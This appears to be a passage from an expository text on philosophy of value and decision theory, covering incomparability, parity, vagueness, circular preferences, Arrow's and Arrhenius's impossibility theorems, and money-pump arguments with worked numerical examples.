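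Philosophers who think the small-improvement argument reveals something real disagree about what it reveals. Chang, in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), says they have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". To keep the dispute clear, we can call two options incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good.

#### Raz and incomparability

Raz thinks that the legal and musical careers are incomparable, and that there is nothing more to find out about which is better. A person can still choose for good reasons, because she has good reasons for each career, even though together they don't determine which one she should choose.

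Raz also argues that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. A person would normally be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz's explanation is that believing companionship and money to be incomparable is part of what it takes to be a companion at all. He doesn't say that companionship is worth more than money, since that would make everyone who puts money first unreasonable. Andersson and Hsieh report Chang's objection that this account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The objection seems right, but it is less damaging if the question is about a person's own values, which may well depend on the relationships she has.

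Elizabeth Anderson gives a more practical reason for not comparing. She thinks that a comparison with no practical purpose is neither true nor false, and that ranking every work of art by merit would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson considers pointless. An art museum with a limited budget, for example, has to make some of them.

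#### Chang and parity

Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but she thinks they may be "on a par", a fourth way of comparing alongside better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative. They worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal, yet it seems wrong to say their creativity can't be compared.

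She argues for this by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor. Chang's principle is that if two very different things can be compared, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable. She applies this principle at each step back up the series and concludes that Mozart can be compared with Michelangelo too.

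The three jobs show that anyone who resists this must deny Chang's principle. If A's pay score falls to 8.5, A still beats B when pay counts most, by 6.35 to 6.3, so the jobs remain unranked. At 8.3, A's total falls to 6.25 and B wins on both weightings. A difference of 0.2 points in the pay score turns a gap in the ranking into a definite preference for B. If such gaps are cases where no comparison is possible, Chang's principle is false. If the principle is true, the unranked jobs must be comparable in some other way, as she believes.

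In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that the argument seems to work only because "comparable with" is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't a heap, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, each step from one sculptor to the next may look harmless even if the whole series isn't. Chang anticipated this objection and argued that her series is different, but her principle looks very much like the one about grains.

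The difference between Raz and Chang affects which choices count as justified. Under what Amartya Sen calls maximisation, a person may choose any option that isn't worse than another, so either career is fine. Chang thinks that a choice is justified only if some positive comparison supports it. If Chang is right, the person is free to commit herself to one career when the two are on a par, but she has no justified choice if they can't be compared at all.

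Wlodek Rabinowicz defines one option as better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two options as on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. On this account, two careers could be on a par even though everybody who considers them has a definite preference. A person could therefore have complete preferences without misjudging anything, even if some of the options are on a par.

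#### Broome and vagueness

John Broome thinks the apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help, because the word "bald" has no precise boundary. "Better" may be vague too. On this view, each of the woman's weightings is an acceptable way of making "better overall" precise. It is true that A is better than B, worse than B, or equally good, because each weighting gives one of these results. But the result differs between weightings, so it is indeterminate which one holds.

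This differs from incomparability, which for Raz means that all three claims are false. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the argument of that name can't distinguish the two. We may be unwilling to call either career better because neither is, or because it is indeterminate whether one is.

Broome also argues against allowing both vagueness and incomparability. Imagine a series of versions of job A, from one that is clearly worse than B to one that is clearly better. Suppose the versions in the middle are incomparable with B. We would expect the upper edge of this region to be vague, so that for some version it is unclear whether it is better than B or only incomparable with it. It is false that B is better than this version, but not false that this version is better than B.

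Under Broome's "collapsing principle", the version is better than B in such a case because it has a clear advantage. The case would then be clear, and the incomparable region would need a sharp edge. Broome concludes that we should keep vagueness and give up incomparability. His argument depends heavily on the principle, and several philosophers have offered counterexamples to it. A defender of incomparability can also say that being a borderline case of "better" is not a clear advantage of the relevant kind.

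A simpler argument for Broome's view is that we already have to accept that words like "better" are vague, so if vagueness explains the examples, we don't need a further kind of gap or a fourth relation. Derek Parfit resisted this explanation. He thought that a poet and a novelist might be only imprecisely comparable in literary merit, and that this imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague.

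#### Ignorance

Finally, there may be a complete ranking that the person doesn't know. One weighting might be right for the woman, though she can't tell which. A small pay rise would then fail to persuade her for the same reason a minor clue often fails to settle a hard factual question. Some philosophers add that a complete ranking must exist, because the logic of comparison requires that, of any two things, one is at least as good as the other.

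This explanation removes the puzzle, but it is hard to see what would make one weighting correct if nothing in the woman's thoughts, feelings or circumstances favoured it. The explanation is more plausible for ordinary indecision, where she has never done either kind of work and would soon discover which she liked once she tried them.

Ignorance and incomparability also have different practical consequences. If the woman thought that each weighting was equally likely to be right, and that a point was worth the same on both, she could treat the decision as a gamble. Her averages of 6.45 for B and 5.85 for A would then be expected values, and she should take B. If the jobs are incomparable, she has no reason to average the scores, and she can reasonably take A. Whether a series of such choices could leave her in a worse job is a separate problem.

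### Absolute priority

Some people claim that one value matters so much that no amount of another could outweigh it. Their preferences can be complete, transitive and independent, but they violate continuity, so no single utility function represents them.

Suppose a father gives time with his family absolute priority over pay. He compares gambles by the average family time they offer and considers pay only to break ties. He has three options:

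| Option | Family time | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 9 |
| M | 6 | 3 |
| N | 5 | 9 |

He prefers L to M for the extra pay, and M to N for the extra family time. Continuity requires some gamble between L and N that he likes exactly as much as M. But any gamble with a chance of N offers an average of less than 6 for family time, so he ranks it below M, even if the chance of L is 99.9%. When the chance of L is 100%, he prefers it to M, so no gamble between L and N leaves him indifferent.

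If the father faced only these three certain outcomes, we could represent his order by numbering them 3, 2 and 1. Numbers can't represent his preferences over gambles, because the difference between M and N would have to be infinitely larger than the difference between L and M. Benavoli and colleagues describe such preferences with an ordered list of utilities, using the later ones only to break ties, and point out that many ethical theories contain priorities of this kind. The father knows exactly what he prefers in every case, so it would be strange to call his values incoherent. His violation of continuity shows only that one number per outcome can't describe them.

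Many people who think they have absolute priorities may not have them. A mother might refuse to give up a particular evening with her children for any amount of money and still satisfy continuity. Suppose the evening has a utility of 2 to her, and the value of additional money falls quickly enough that no sum is worth more than 1. She would never sell the evening, but she would accept a 1% chance of losing it in return for a pay rise worth 0.03, because that chance lowers her expected utility by only 0.02.

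To violate continuity, she would have to refuse every such risk, however small the chance and however large the reward, and few people do this. Parents who would not trade their child's life for any number of birthday parties still drive the child to parties, although driving is slightly dangerous. This suggests that they give safety a very large but finite weight, unless they are ignoring a risk that, by their own values, they should not take.

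## Circular rankings and principles that cannot all hold

The woman with three job offers got a consistent ranking by deciding how much pay, interest and family time each mattered to her. Suppose she would rather not put weights on these things, and simply prefers whichever of two jobs is better on most counts. Her scores put the jobs in these orders:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
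| Pay | A | B | C |
| Interest | B | C | A |
| Family time | C | A | B |

Suppose a woman is comparing three jobs on pay, interest and family time, and of any two jobs she prefers the one that is better on at least two of these criteria. Job A beats B on pay and family time, B beats C on pay and interest, and C beats A on interest and family time. Her preferences run in a circle, though each follows from a rule that sounds sensible.

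### Counting criteria

In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi derives the same circular ranking for three universities compared on research, teaching and outside impact. He argues that circular preferences can be quite reasonable, because it is natural to go by the majority of the criteria when they are about equally important.

But the equal importance of the criteria is a poor reason for counting how many each job wins. If a point is worth the same on every criterion, each of the three jobs scores 18 in total, so they tie. Each job beats one rival by three points on two criteria and loses to it by six points on the third. The circle appears only because counting gives a six-point loss the same weight as a three-point gain.

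Counting can even give two answers about a single pair. In another of Nurmi's examples, a voter compares candidates X and Y on three policy issues, using five criteria such as experience and negotiating skill. On three of the criteria, X is better for two of the three issues. On the other two, Y is better for every issue. If the voter first decides who wins each criterion, X wins by three to two. If she first decides who wins each issue, Y wins all three. Nurmi concludes that she may have no preference between them. The counting rule seems more likely to be at fault, because its answer depends on the order of counting.

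People may still use the rule. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

- X was very intelligent, plain and well off.
- Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor.
- Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich.

If each pair of partners is compared by counting the criteria on which each does better, X ranks above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Seventeen students, or 27%, had exactly these preferences, and nobody had the reverse cycle. The other 45 had consistent preferences, and 21 of them ranked the partners in the order X, Y, Z. May concluded that utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately.

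His numbers don't show whether the 17 were counting. The students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29. If each student had answered the three questions independently, with probabilities matching these totals, about 19 would have produced this circle and about one the opposite circle. The results therefore fit students who wavered between answers about as well as students with a settled circular preference.

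Asking people the same question repeatedly is a better test. In *Transitive mate preferences*, Wang, He and He had participants choose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for both short and long relationships. They compared four models that assume transitive preferences with four that allow circular ones, and the transitive models described the choices better overall. Some people may still have circular preferences about partners, but May's experiment is weak evidence that many do.

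### Arrow's theorem for one person

Perhaps some other rule would avoid circles without needing weights. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do this if it has to meet some apparently mild conditions. His theorem concerns combining several people's rankings into one ranking for society, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that we can put one person's criteria in place of the people, as May did. The conditions then become:

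- The method works however the criteria happen to rank the options.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- An option that is better than another on every criterion is better overall.
- No criterion is a "dictator", meaning that the overall ranking agrees with it whenever it favours one option over another.
- How two options compare overall depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

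With more than two options, no method satisfies all five.

A special case shows how the trouble arises. Suppose a method treats all three criteria alike and all options alike. Whenever two criteria favour one option and the third favours the other, it must then always give the same kind of verdict. If the option with two criteria wins, jobs A, B and C form a circle. If the option with one criterion wins, they form the opposite circle. The only remaining verdict is a tie, which fails for these jobs:

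| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | D | E | F |
| Interest | E | D | F |
| Family time | D | F | E |

D ties with E, and E ties with F, because each pair splits the criteria two to one. D should therefore tie with F, but D is better than F on every criterion. Arrow's proof is harder because he didn't assume that the criteria count equally, only that no single criterion always decides the ranking.

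Familiar methods each break a different condition. Comparing options by how many criteria favor each can produce circular rankings. Giving one value absolute priority over the others makes that value a dictator. Giving options points for their place in each ranking breaks the last condition. Suppose there are four jobs, with four points for first place and one for last. If the order is A, B, C, D on pay and B, A, C, D on each of the other two criteria, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If B then falls to last place on pay, its total drops to 9 and A wins, though A and B are still in the same order on every criterion.

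That change is not obviously a fault. B fell below C and D, which suggests that its pay has become much worse, and that seems relevant. The places of two options in a ranking roughly indicate how far apart they are, but the last condition rules out using this information.

Susan Hurley objected that the first condition is inappropriate for moral values. Voters can change their minds, but a value such as fairness can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a method needn't work for every combination of rankings. Some versions of the theorem need only one set of rankings, but they assume that if the criteria divide in the same way over two pairs of options, the overall verdict must be the same for both. The woman would then have to make the same choice between a well-paid job and an interesting one whether the difference in pay was £50 or £50,000.

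She can avoid this problem by considering how much the jobs differ on each criterion, as well as which is better. If she scores each job on each criterion and adds the scores with fixed weights, she meets all five conditions, restated for scores. But the scores for different criteria have to be comparable. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless we can also compare strengths between people. Similarly, the woman needs some idea of how much extra pay would make up for duller work. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* reaches a similar conclusion, that good methods of combining the dimensions of one person's welfare depend on whether we can measure those dimensions and compare them with one another. If she can make only rough comparisons, she may be unable to rank some jobs against each other, but her ranking needn't be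 circular.

The same problems arise outside questions of value. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, point out that how democratic a country is depends on whether it holds elections, but also on voter turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its judges. Samir Okasha has argued that Arrow's theorem threatens the way scientists choose between theories, since they have to weigh simplicity, scope and fit with the data. Scientists can at least aim at the truth, but there may be no further fact about which job is best for the woman.

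### Steps too small to notice

Circular rankings can also come from a long series of small changes. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a short example with three cups of coffee. A drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar for her health, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three to one.

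Warren Quinn described a more serious case in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each step up raises the current by too little for him to feel the difference. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back. Each step seems worth taking, because he gets the money and feels no worse. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return it all to go back to 0.

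Quinn thought the man's preferences were natural and that we shouldn't simply dismiss them as irrational. He advised the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though going one step further would always look better when he got there.

Those who want to keep transitivity can reply that there may be a difference in how bad it feels even if he can't feel the difference. The coffee drinker can detect the second lump indirectly, because three lumps taste sweeter to her than one but not sweeter than two. One lump and two must therefore differ in taste, although she can't tell them apart side by side. Her rule of ignoring taste when she can't notice a difference saves trouble in a single choice but is unreliable over a series of choices.

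The same reply applies to the self-torturer. Suppose that being at setting *n* is as bad for him as losing 12.5 × *n*² dollars. At 1,000 the pain outweighs the money by $2.5 million. At 400 he has $4 million and pain equivalent to losing $2 million, so he is $2 million better off than when he started. The next step pays $10,000 but adds pain equivalent to losing $10,012.50, leaving him $12.50 worse off. He has a consistent ranking with 400 at the top, but he could never find that setting by comparing neighbouring ones. Quinn's advice to decide in advance is still good, because the man can judge widely separated settings much better than adjacent ones.

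This reply assumes that tiny differences in pain exist and add up. Someone who thinks only noticeable differences matter will reject it, but must then explain how 1,000 steps that make no difference can together produce agony.

### Spectrum arguments

In the 1990s, Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin put forward arguments that don't depend on unnoticeable differences. Four years of pain only 1% less intense than torture would surely be worse than two years of torture, and eight years of pain 1% milder again would be worse still. After 459 such steps, the pain is less than a hundredth as intense as the torture, perhaps a mild ache, and it lasts vastly longer than the universe has existed. If "worse than" is transitive, this ache is worse than two years of torture, which many people find impossible to believe.

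Temkin and Rachels concluded that "worse than", all things considered, is not transitive. On Temkin's account, different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration matters a lot when two pains are almost equally intense, but much less, or not at all, when one is torture and the other is an ache. If so, we can't score each experience on its own and then compare the scores, because how bad an experience is depends on what we compare it with.

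One way to keep transitivity is to accept that the endless ache is worse. John Broome and others warn that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers. Nobody can imagine an ache that lasts 2⁴⁶⁰ years, and a person who tries will probably imagine just a very long one. This explains why the conclusion might seem false even if it were true, but it gives no independent reason to believe the conclusion.

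Another way is to deny one of the steps. If a pain's badness is its intensity multiplied by *t*/(*t* + 1), where *t* is its duration in years, extra time always makes the pain worse, but by less and less.

| Years | Intensity | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 99 | 79.2 |
| 8 | 98.0 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 97.0 | 91.3 |
| 32 | 96.1 | 93.1 |
| 64 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| 128 | 94.1 | 93.4 |

On this formula, the first five steps make things worse, but the sixth makes them slightly better. A pain of intensity 1 can never have a badness above 1, so no mild ache is as bad as the torture. The ranking is consistent and fits the judgement about the two ends of the series.

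The drawback is that 128 years of terrible pain counts as slightly better than 64 years of pain that is barely more intense. If extra time lost its importance more slowly, the first step that counts as an improvement would come later, but no formula of this kind can avoid such a step. If every step made things worse, transitivity would make the ache worse than the torture. The series can look convincing partly because we consider one step and assume that the others are like it.

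It may also be indeterminate which step fails, just as it may be indeterminate which grain's removal stops a pile of sand from being a heap. Philosophers who accept gaps in the ranking can say that some of the middle pains are incomparable with their neighbours. Either view is easier to believe than a sharp boundary at the sixth step. But both deny that every step clearly makes things worse, so anyone who is certain of each step and certain how the two ends compare has to give up transitivity.

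### Adding people

Principles about populations also lead to circular rankings. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compares three possible populations. In the version below, the levels measure how well people's lives go, and any life above 0 is worth living.

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
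| A+ | The same 1,000 at 100, and 1,000 more at 40 | 140,000 | 70 |
| B | 2,000 people at 75 | 150,000 | 75 |

A+ doesn't seem worse than A. The original people are just as well off, and the extra people have lives they are glad to live. We can suppose that the two groups live on separate continents and don't know about each other, so the inequality involves no injustice.

B seems better than A+. It has the same number of people, but total and average well-being are higher and everyone is equally well off. The better-off half have 25 less each than in A+, but the worse-off half have 35 more each.

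It seems to follow that B isn't worse than A. Yet many people think that B is worse, because everyone in B is considerably less well off than everyone in A. The three judgements can't all be true, because if A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgement.

Someone who accepts that B is at least as good as A can repeat the argument. Each round doubles the population and lowers everyone's level by a quarter. After 17 rounds there are about 131 million people at a level of 0.75, with lives barely worth living, and the argument implies that this population is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

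Consistent rankings of the three populations are easy to find. Ranking them by total wellbeing gives the order B, A+, A. Ranking them by average wellbeing gives A, B, A+. Adding up how far each life is above or below a critical level, such as 60, also gives A, B, A+, with totals of 40,000 for A, 30,000 for B and 20,000 for A+.

Each of these rules has unwelcome results in other cases. The total rule leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The average rule implies that, starting from A, adding one person in misery at −100 would be better than adding 1,000 people at 40, because the first lowers the average to 99.8 and the second lowers it to 70. The critical-level rule gives the same ranking, because one person at −100 takes 160 off the total and 1,000 people at 40 take off 20,000. Arrhenius called results of this kind the Sadistic Conclusion.

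Mixing the rules doesn't obviously help. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers a fixed exchange rate between total and average wellbeing. Suppose we add the total to 1,000 times the average. With 1,000 people, the two terms are equal. With a million people, the first is 1,000 times the second, so for large populations the mixture behaves almost exactly like the total rule.

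### Arrhenius's theorem

It would be natural to hope for a cleverer rule that avoids all these results. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems that limit what any such rule could do. One of them, which Eckersley describes as the simplest, has four conditions:

- *Quality.* There is some population whose members all have the same, very high wellbeing and which is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive wellbeing.
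- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make a population worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* Take any high, middle and low level of wellbeing, and any group at the high level. If there are enough other people at the low level, it would be at least as good for everybody to be at the middle level.
- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

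No ranking satisfies all four. To see why, suppose that 1,000 people at level 100 are the kind of population the quality condition describes, and that levels 1, 2 and 3 are all very low.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 |
| Q | The same 1,000 at 101, and 999,000 more at 1 |
| R | 1,000,000 people at 2 |
| S | 1,000,000 people at 3 |

Q is at least as good as P by dominance addition, since the original people gain and the new people's lives are worth living. R is at least as good as Q by inequality aversion. (If 999,000 people at level 1 aren't enough for this, we can add more.) S is better than R by egalitarian dominance. By transitivity, S is better than P. But the quality condition makes P at least as good as S.

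This is harder to escape than the mere addition paradox. Dominance addition requires that the original people benefit from the change, so an opponent can't object that adding people does nothing for them. Egalitarian dominance is almost impossible to deny. The quality condition requires only that some excellent population is at least as good as every population of barely worthwhile lives, however large.

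Inequality aversion is perhaps the principle most open to doubt. In the example, it requires 1,000 people to give up nearly everything good in their lives so that 999,000 others can each have a little more. Rejecting it because no number of tiny benefits could justify such losses would give the best-off people a kind of absolute priority, which also seems hard to defend. Some philosophers instead reject the quality condition. Michael Huemer has defended the Repugnant Conclusion, arguing that it only appears unacceptable.

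### Tiny chances of enormous value

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found a similar three-way choice in "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values" (2021). In a simplified version, someone is certain to live for one more happy year. She can trade this for a 99.9% chance of ten happy years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. She can then trade that gamble for one with ten times as many years but 0.999 times the chance of getting them, and so on for as long as she likes.

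Each exchange seems good, because she gives up a thousandth of her chance for ten times as much life. After 10,000 exchanges, she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years and will otherwise die at once. Most people would rather have the certain year.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value such gambles has one of three features:

- It is *reckless*. It prefers a tiny chance of something good enough to any certain benefit, however small the chance.
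- It is *timid*. At some point it turns down a slight increase in risk, however much better the possible reward becomes.
- It rejects transitivity.

Maximising expected years of life is reckless. Maximising a utility that has an upper limit is timid, because once a prize's utility is close to the limit, making the prize ten or a million times larger adds almost nothing. Both theories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for gambles of this kind, so we can't use the axioms to choose between them.

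A utility function with a limit seems easier to accept than one without when a person is planning her own life, since she may not care much about the difference between living a billion years and ten billion. It is harder to accept when the good is other people's lives. If a billion happy lives are already close to the limit, saving ten billion people would count as little better than saving one billion, though each of the extra nine billion has as much to lose as the rest.

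### What to give up

Someone faced with principles that can't all hold can reject one, give up transitivity, allow gaps in the ranking, or remain unsure which ranking is right.

Giving up transitivity lets her keep all her judgements about pairs of options, but it makes choosing among three or more harder, because no option in a circle is best. Gustafsson discusses a rule that she should rule out an option only if some alternative beats both it and everything it beats. In a circle of three, this rules out nothing. She may choose any of them, so the judgements she wanted to preserve don't help her choose. Trading between the options may also cost her money, though that wouldn't settle whether she is irrational.

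Allowing gaps is less drastic, but one gap isn't enough. Suppose she decides that Q and P can't be ranked, and keeps the other three comparisons. P is at least as good as S, S is better than R, and R is at least as good as Q. By transitivity, P is better than Q, so they can be ranked after all, and dominance addition is false. Eckersley proves that for any circle of this kind, she has to leave at least two of the comparisons open to avoid violating any of the conditions. She could, for example, leave both Q and S unranked against P. She could then say that S is better than R, and R at least as good as Q, without saying how any of them compares with P.

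This weakens the principles. Under Quality, P is at least as good as S, and now she claims only that P isn't worse. But she no longer has to deny outright anything she found compelling, and two gaps are a small drawback if some comparisons between populations are as hard as they seem.

Eckersley's other proposal is to spread confidence over several complete rankings. Every such ranking breaks at least one of Arrhenius's four conditions, so their probabilities of being broken must add up to at least 100%. At least one condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being broken. A person could be 75% confident in each condition, but not 90% confident in each. More generally, in a circle of *n* comparisons, at least one has at least a 1 in *n* chance of being wrong.

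This is a reasonable description of someone who finds all four principles attractive and knows that they conflict, but it is less useful as a guide to action. Eckersley lists several things this person could do when the ranking doesn't settle a choice, including waiting, seeking advice, choosing at random and looking for a better option, but concedes that none is ideal.

Philosophers disagree about whether the conflict is in people's values or only in their opinions about those values. If there are facts about which populations are better, and "better" is transitive and complete, at least one of Arrhenius's conditions is false. A person who accepts them all then has at least one false belief, like the author in the preface paradox, but still has a consistent set of beliefs to aim at.

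If a person's values are only her own attitudes, there may be no such fact for her to discover. Her principles are then inconsistent, not merely in conflict, because they apply to all possible populations and no ranking of those populations satisfies every principle.

Even then, what she cares about may be consistent, although her general verdicts about what is better overall are not. She can care about the number of good lives, the quality of the best lives and equality, and still rank all four populations, just as the woman ranked the jobs. Eckersley traces the theorems to competing objectives, but these produce an impossibility only if she also commits to letting one objective prevail in one kind of case and a different one in another, whatever ranking results.

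Some of these commitments are easier to abandon than others. The woman who counts criteria would probably stop once she saw that her rule ignores how much better one job is than another, and she would lose nothing she valued. The self-torturer might accept that some steps harm him without his noticing. Arrhenius's conditions are harder to give up, because people who understand the proof often still find each of them compelling. Dropping one would make their principles consistent, but many would regret it and would disagree about which one to drop.

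## Whether incoherent preferences do harm

A person with circular preferences can still choose something. The best-known argument that she is making a mistake is that a trader could repeatedly take money from her and leave her with the item she started with. Philosophers have used similar arguments against preferences that leave some options unranked relative to each other.

### Three trades

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., whose department head offers him a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate professorship to the assistant one, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the extra $500. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the extra $1,000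 outweighs two steps in rank.

Suppose he starts with the assistant professorship, and the department head charges him $25 for each change.

| Trade | He gives up | He gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | Associate | $25 |
| 2 | Associate | Full | $50 |
| 3 | Full | Assistant | $75 |

In each trade, Mr. S. prefers the job he gets to the one he gives up by more than $25, so he agrees to all three. He ends up with the job he started with and $75 less, and the department head can offer the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

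Davidson and colleagues' main argument in 1955, which they gave before the payments, was that a rational choice is one to which the person prefers no alternative, and that Mr. S. has no such choice. Gustafsson doubts that they meant the payments as a separate proof of irrationality. They may only have wanted to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret whatever he chose.

### Foresight

This money pump proves little, because it doesn't work on someone who knows from the start what offers are coming. A trader who knows more than his customers can take money even from sensible people.

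If Mr. S. knows about all three trades, he can work backwards from the last. He would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave him with the assistant professorship and $75 poorer. He would rather stay an associate professor who has paid $25, so he would refuse the second trade. He therefore makes the first trade and stops. The better job is worth more to him than the $25 he paid, so he has lost nothing by his own standards.

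Gustafsson describes a different series of offers that gets round this. Mr. S. now starts with the full professorship. The department head makes up to three offers, and the bargaining ends as soon as Mr. S. accepts one:

1. He keeps the full professorship and pays $25.
2. He switches to the associate professorship for nothing.
3. He switches to the assistant professorship for nothing.

If he refuses all three offers, he keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But he can predict that he would accept the third, since he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. If he refused the second offer, he would therefore end up as an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate professor, so he would accept the second offer. So if he refused the first, he would end up as an associate professor. He prefers the full professorship to that by more than $25, and this time foresight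 leads him to pay for a position he could have kept for free.

Working backwards often relies on the doubtful assumption that a person will choose sensibly even after choosing foolishly. Gustafsson's series of offers doesn't need this assumption. Suppose Mr. S. could reach the third offer without having made an irrational choice. He would then expect to accept it, so refusing the second would have been irrational. He therefore can't reach the third offer rationally, and the same reasoning shows that he can't reach the second rationally either. The department head could also add more offers before these three, each slightly more expensive than the last and each better, in Mr. S.'s view, than what he expects to end up with otherwise. Gustafsson shows that the price of keeping the job can then exceed $1 million, provided that adding the same small sum to every option wouldn't change Mr. S.'s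 preferences among them.

Preferences can break transitivity without forming a circle. Mr. S. might prefer the full professorship to the associate one and the associate one to the assistant one, but be indifferent between the full and the assistant professorships. Gustafsson turns this into a circle by making the full professorship slightly worse, say by $10. Mr. S. should still prefer it to the associate professorship, but he should now prefer the assistant professorship to it, and the pump works as before. The argument requires that a small loss be enough to break a tie, which is true of indifference but not of gaps.

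### Ignoring the past

Perhaps Mr. S. could resolve to refuse every offer. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even where one would have chosen differently without it. Quinn's advice to the self-torturer, to pick a stopping point and keep to it, is an example.

Gustafsson's main reply is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still get, not on the past. By the third offer, Mr. S. can have either the assistant or the full professorship, and he prefers the assistant professorship. If he keeps the full professorship because of his plan, he is choosing what he likes less. If making the plan changed his preference, he avoids the money pump, but only because his preferences are no longer circular. Gustafsson therefore concludes that defeating the pump in this way supports money-pump arguments.

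Mr. S. might instead care about keeping to his plans, or about not paying for what he could have had for free. Then being a full professor who kept his resolution would be a different outcome from merely being a full professor, and he could prefer the former to the assistant professorship. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because whatever reasons Mr. S. had for his plan no longer apply.

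An example from Mark Machina suggests that the past can matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. She tosses the coin and Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give the treat to Abigail, although she could still give it to Benjamin. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that giving the treat to Benjamin after the toss would be a different and less fair outcome.

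This is a good account of the mother, but it makes the argument depend on which facts about the past a person may reasonably care about. Gustafsson allows fairness but excludes keeping one's resolutions, and he admits that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Many people value keeping their resolutions, and it is hard to see why that should be irrational. But this protects Mr. S. only if he values keeping his resolutions more than the difference between the two jobs.

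### A pump for gaps

The woman with three job offers had two reasonable ways of weighting pay, interest and family time. Job A beat job B on one weighting and lost to it on the other, with or without a pay rise, so she couldn't rank B against either version of A.

Suppose she has job A with the rise and somebody offers her B in exchange. She doesn't prefer either, so she may accept. The same person then offers her A without the rise in exchange for B, and she may accept again. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with a job that is worse on both weightings than the one she began with.

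This pump, which Ruth Chang suggested, is weaker than the one for circles because nothing in the woman's preferences makes her accept either trade. Gustafsson agrees that it is a poor way to make money, but he argues that she should still refuse the first trade. Making both trades is irrational. By the second trade, the better version of A is gone and she has no preference between what is left, so the mistake must be the first. And since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she later happens to do, she should refuse the first trade even if she would have refused the second.

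Gustafsson then describes a pump that exploits this caution. The woman again starts with the better version of A.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She keeps A and pays £100 | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She keeps A and pays £200 | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She gets B for nothing | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She gets B and pays £100 | She keeps A for nothing |

At offer 4, she might accept or refuse, since £100 is too little to settle how A compares with B. At offer 3, refusing could lead her to pay for B and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B, so a cautious person accepts. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between A less £200 and B, and again she might choose either. At offer 1, refusing could cost her £200 instead of £100. The only other possible result of refusing is B, which she doesn't prefer to A less £100. She therefore pays £100 to keep a job that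 she could have kept for free.

Much of Gustafsson's case depends on whether this works. His argument against circular preferences doesn't assume completeness, but his arguments for the rest of transitivity, for independence and for continuity all do. Davidson and colleagues required only that a person be able to compare the options within a given set. They allowed that it may make no sense to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*.

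### Thornley's rule

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that someone with gaps can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. The woman may then swap the better version of A for B, but she won't go on to take the worse version. In the series of four offers, once she has refused to pay £100 for A, she won't pay £200 for it, and once she has refused B for nothing, she won't pay for it. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to B or to A for free, so she has no reason to pay.

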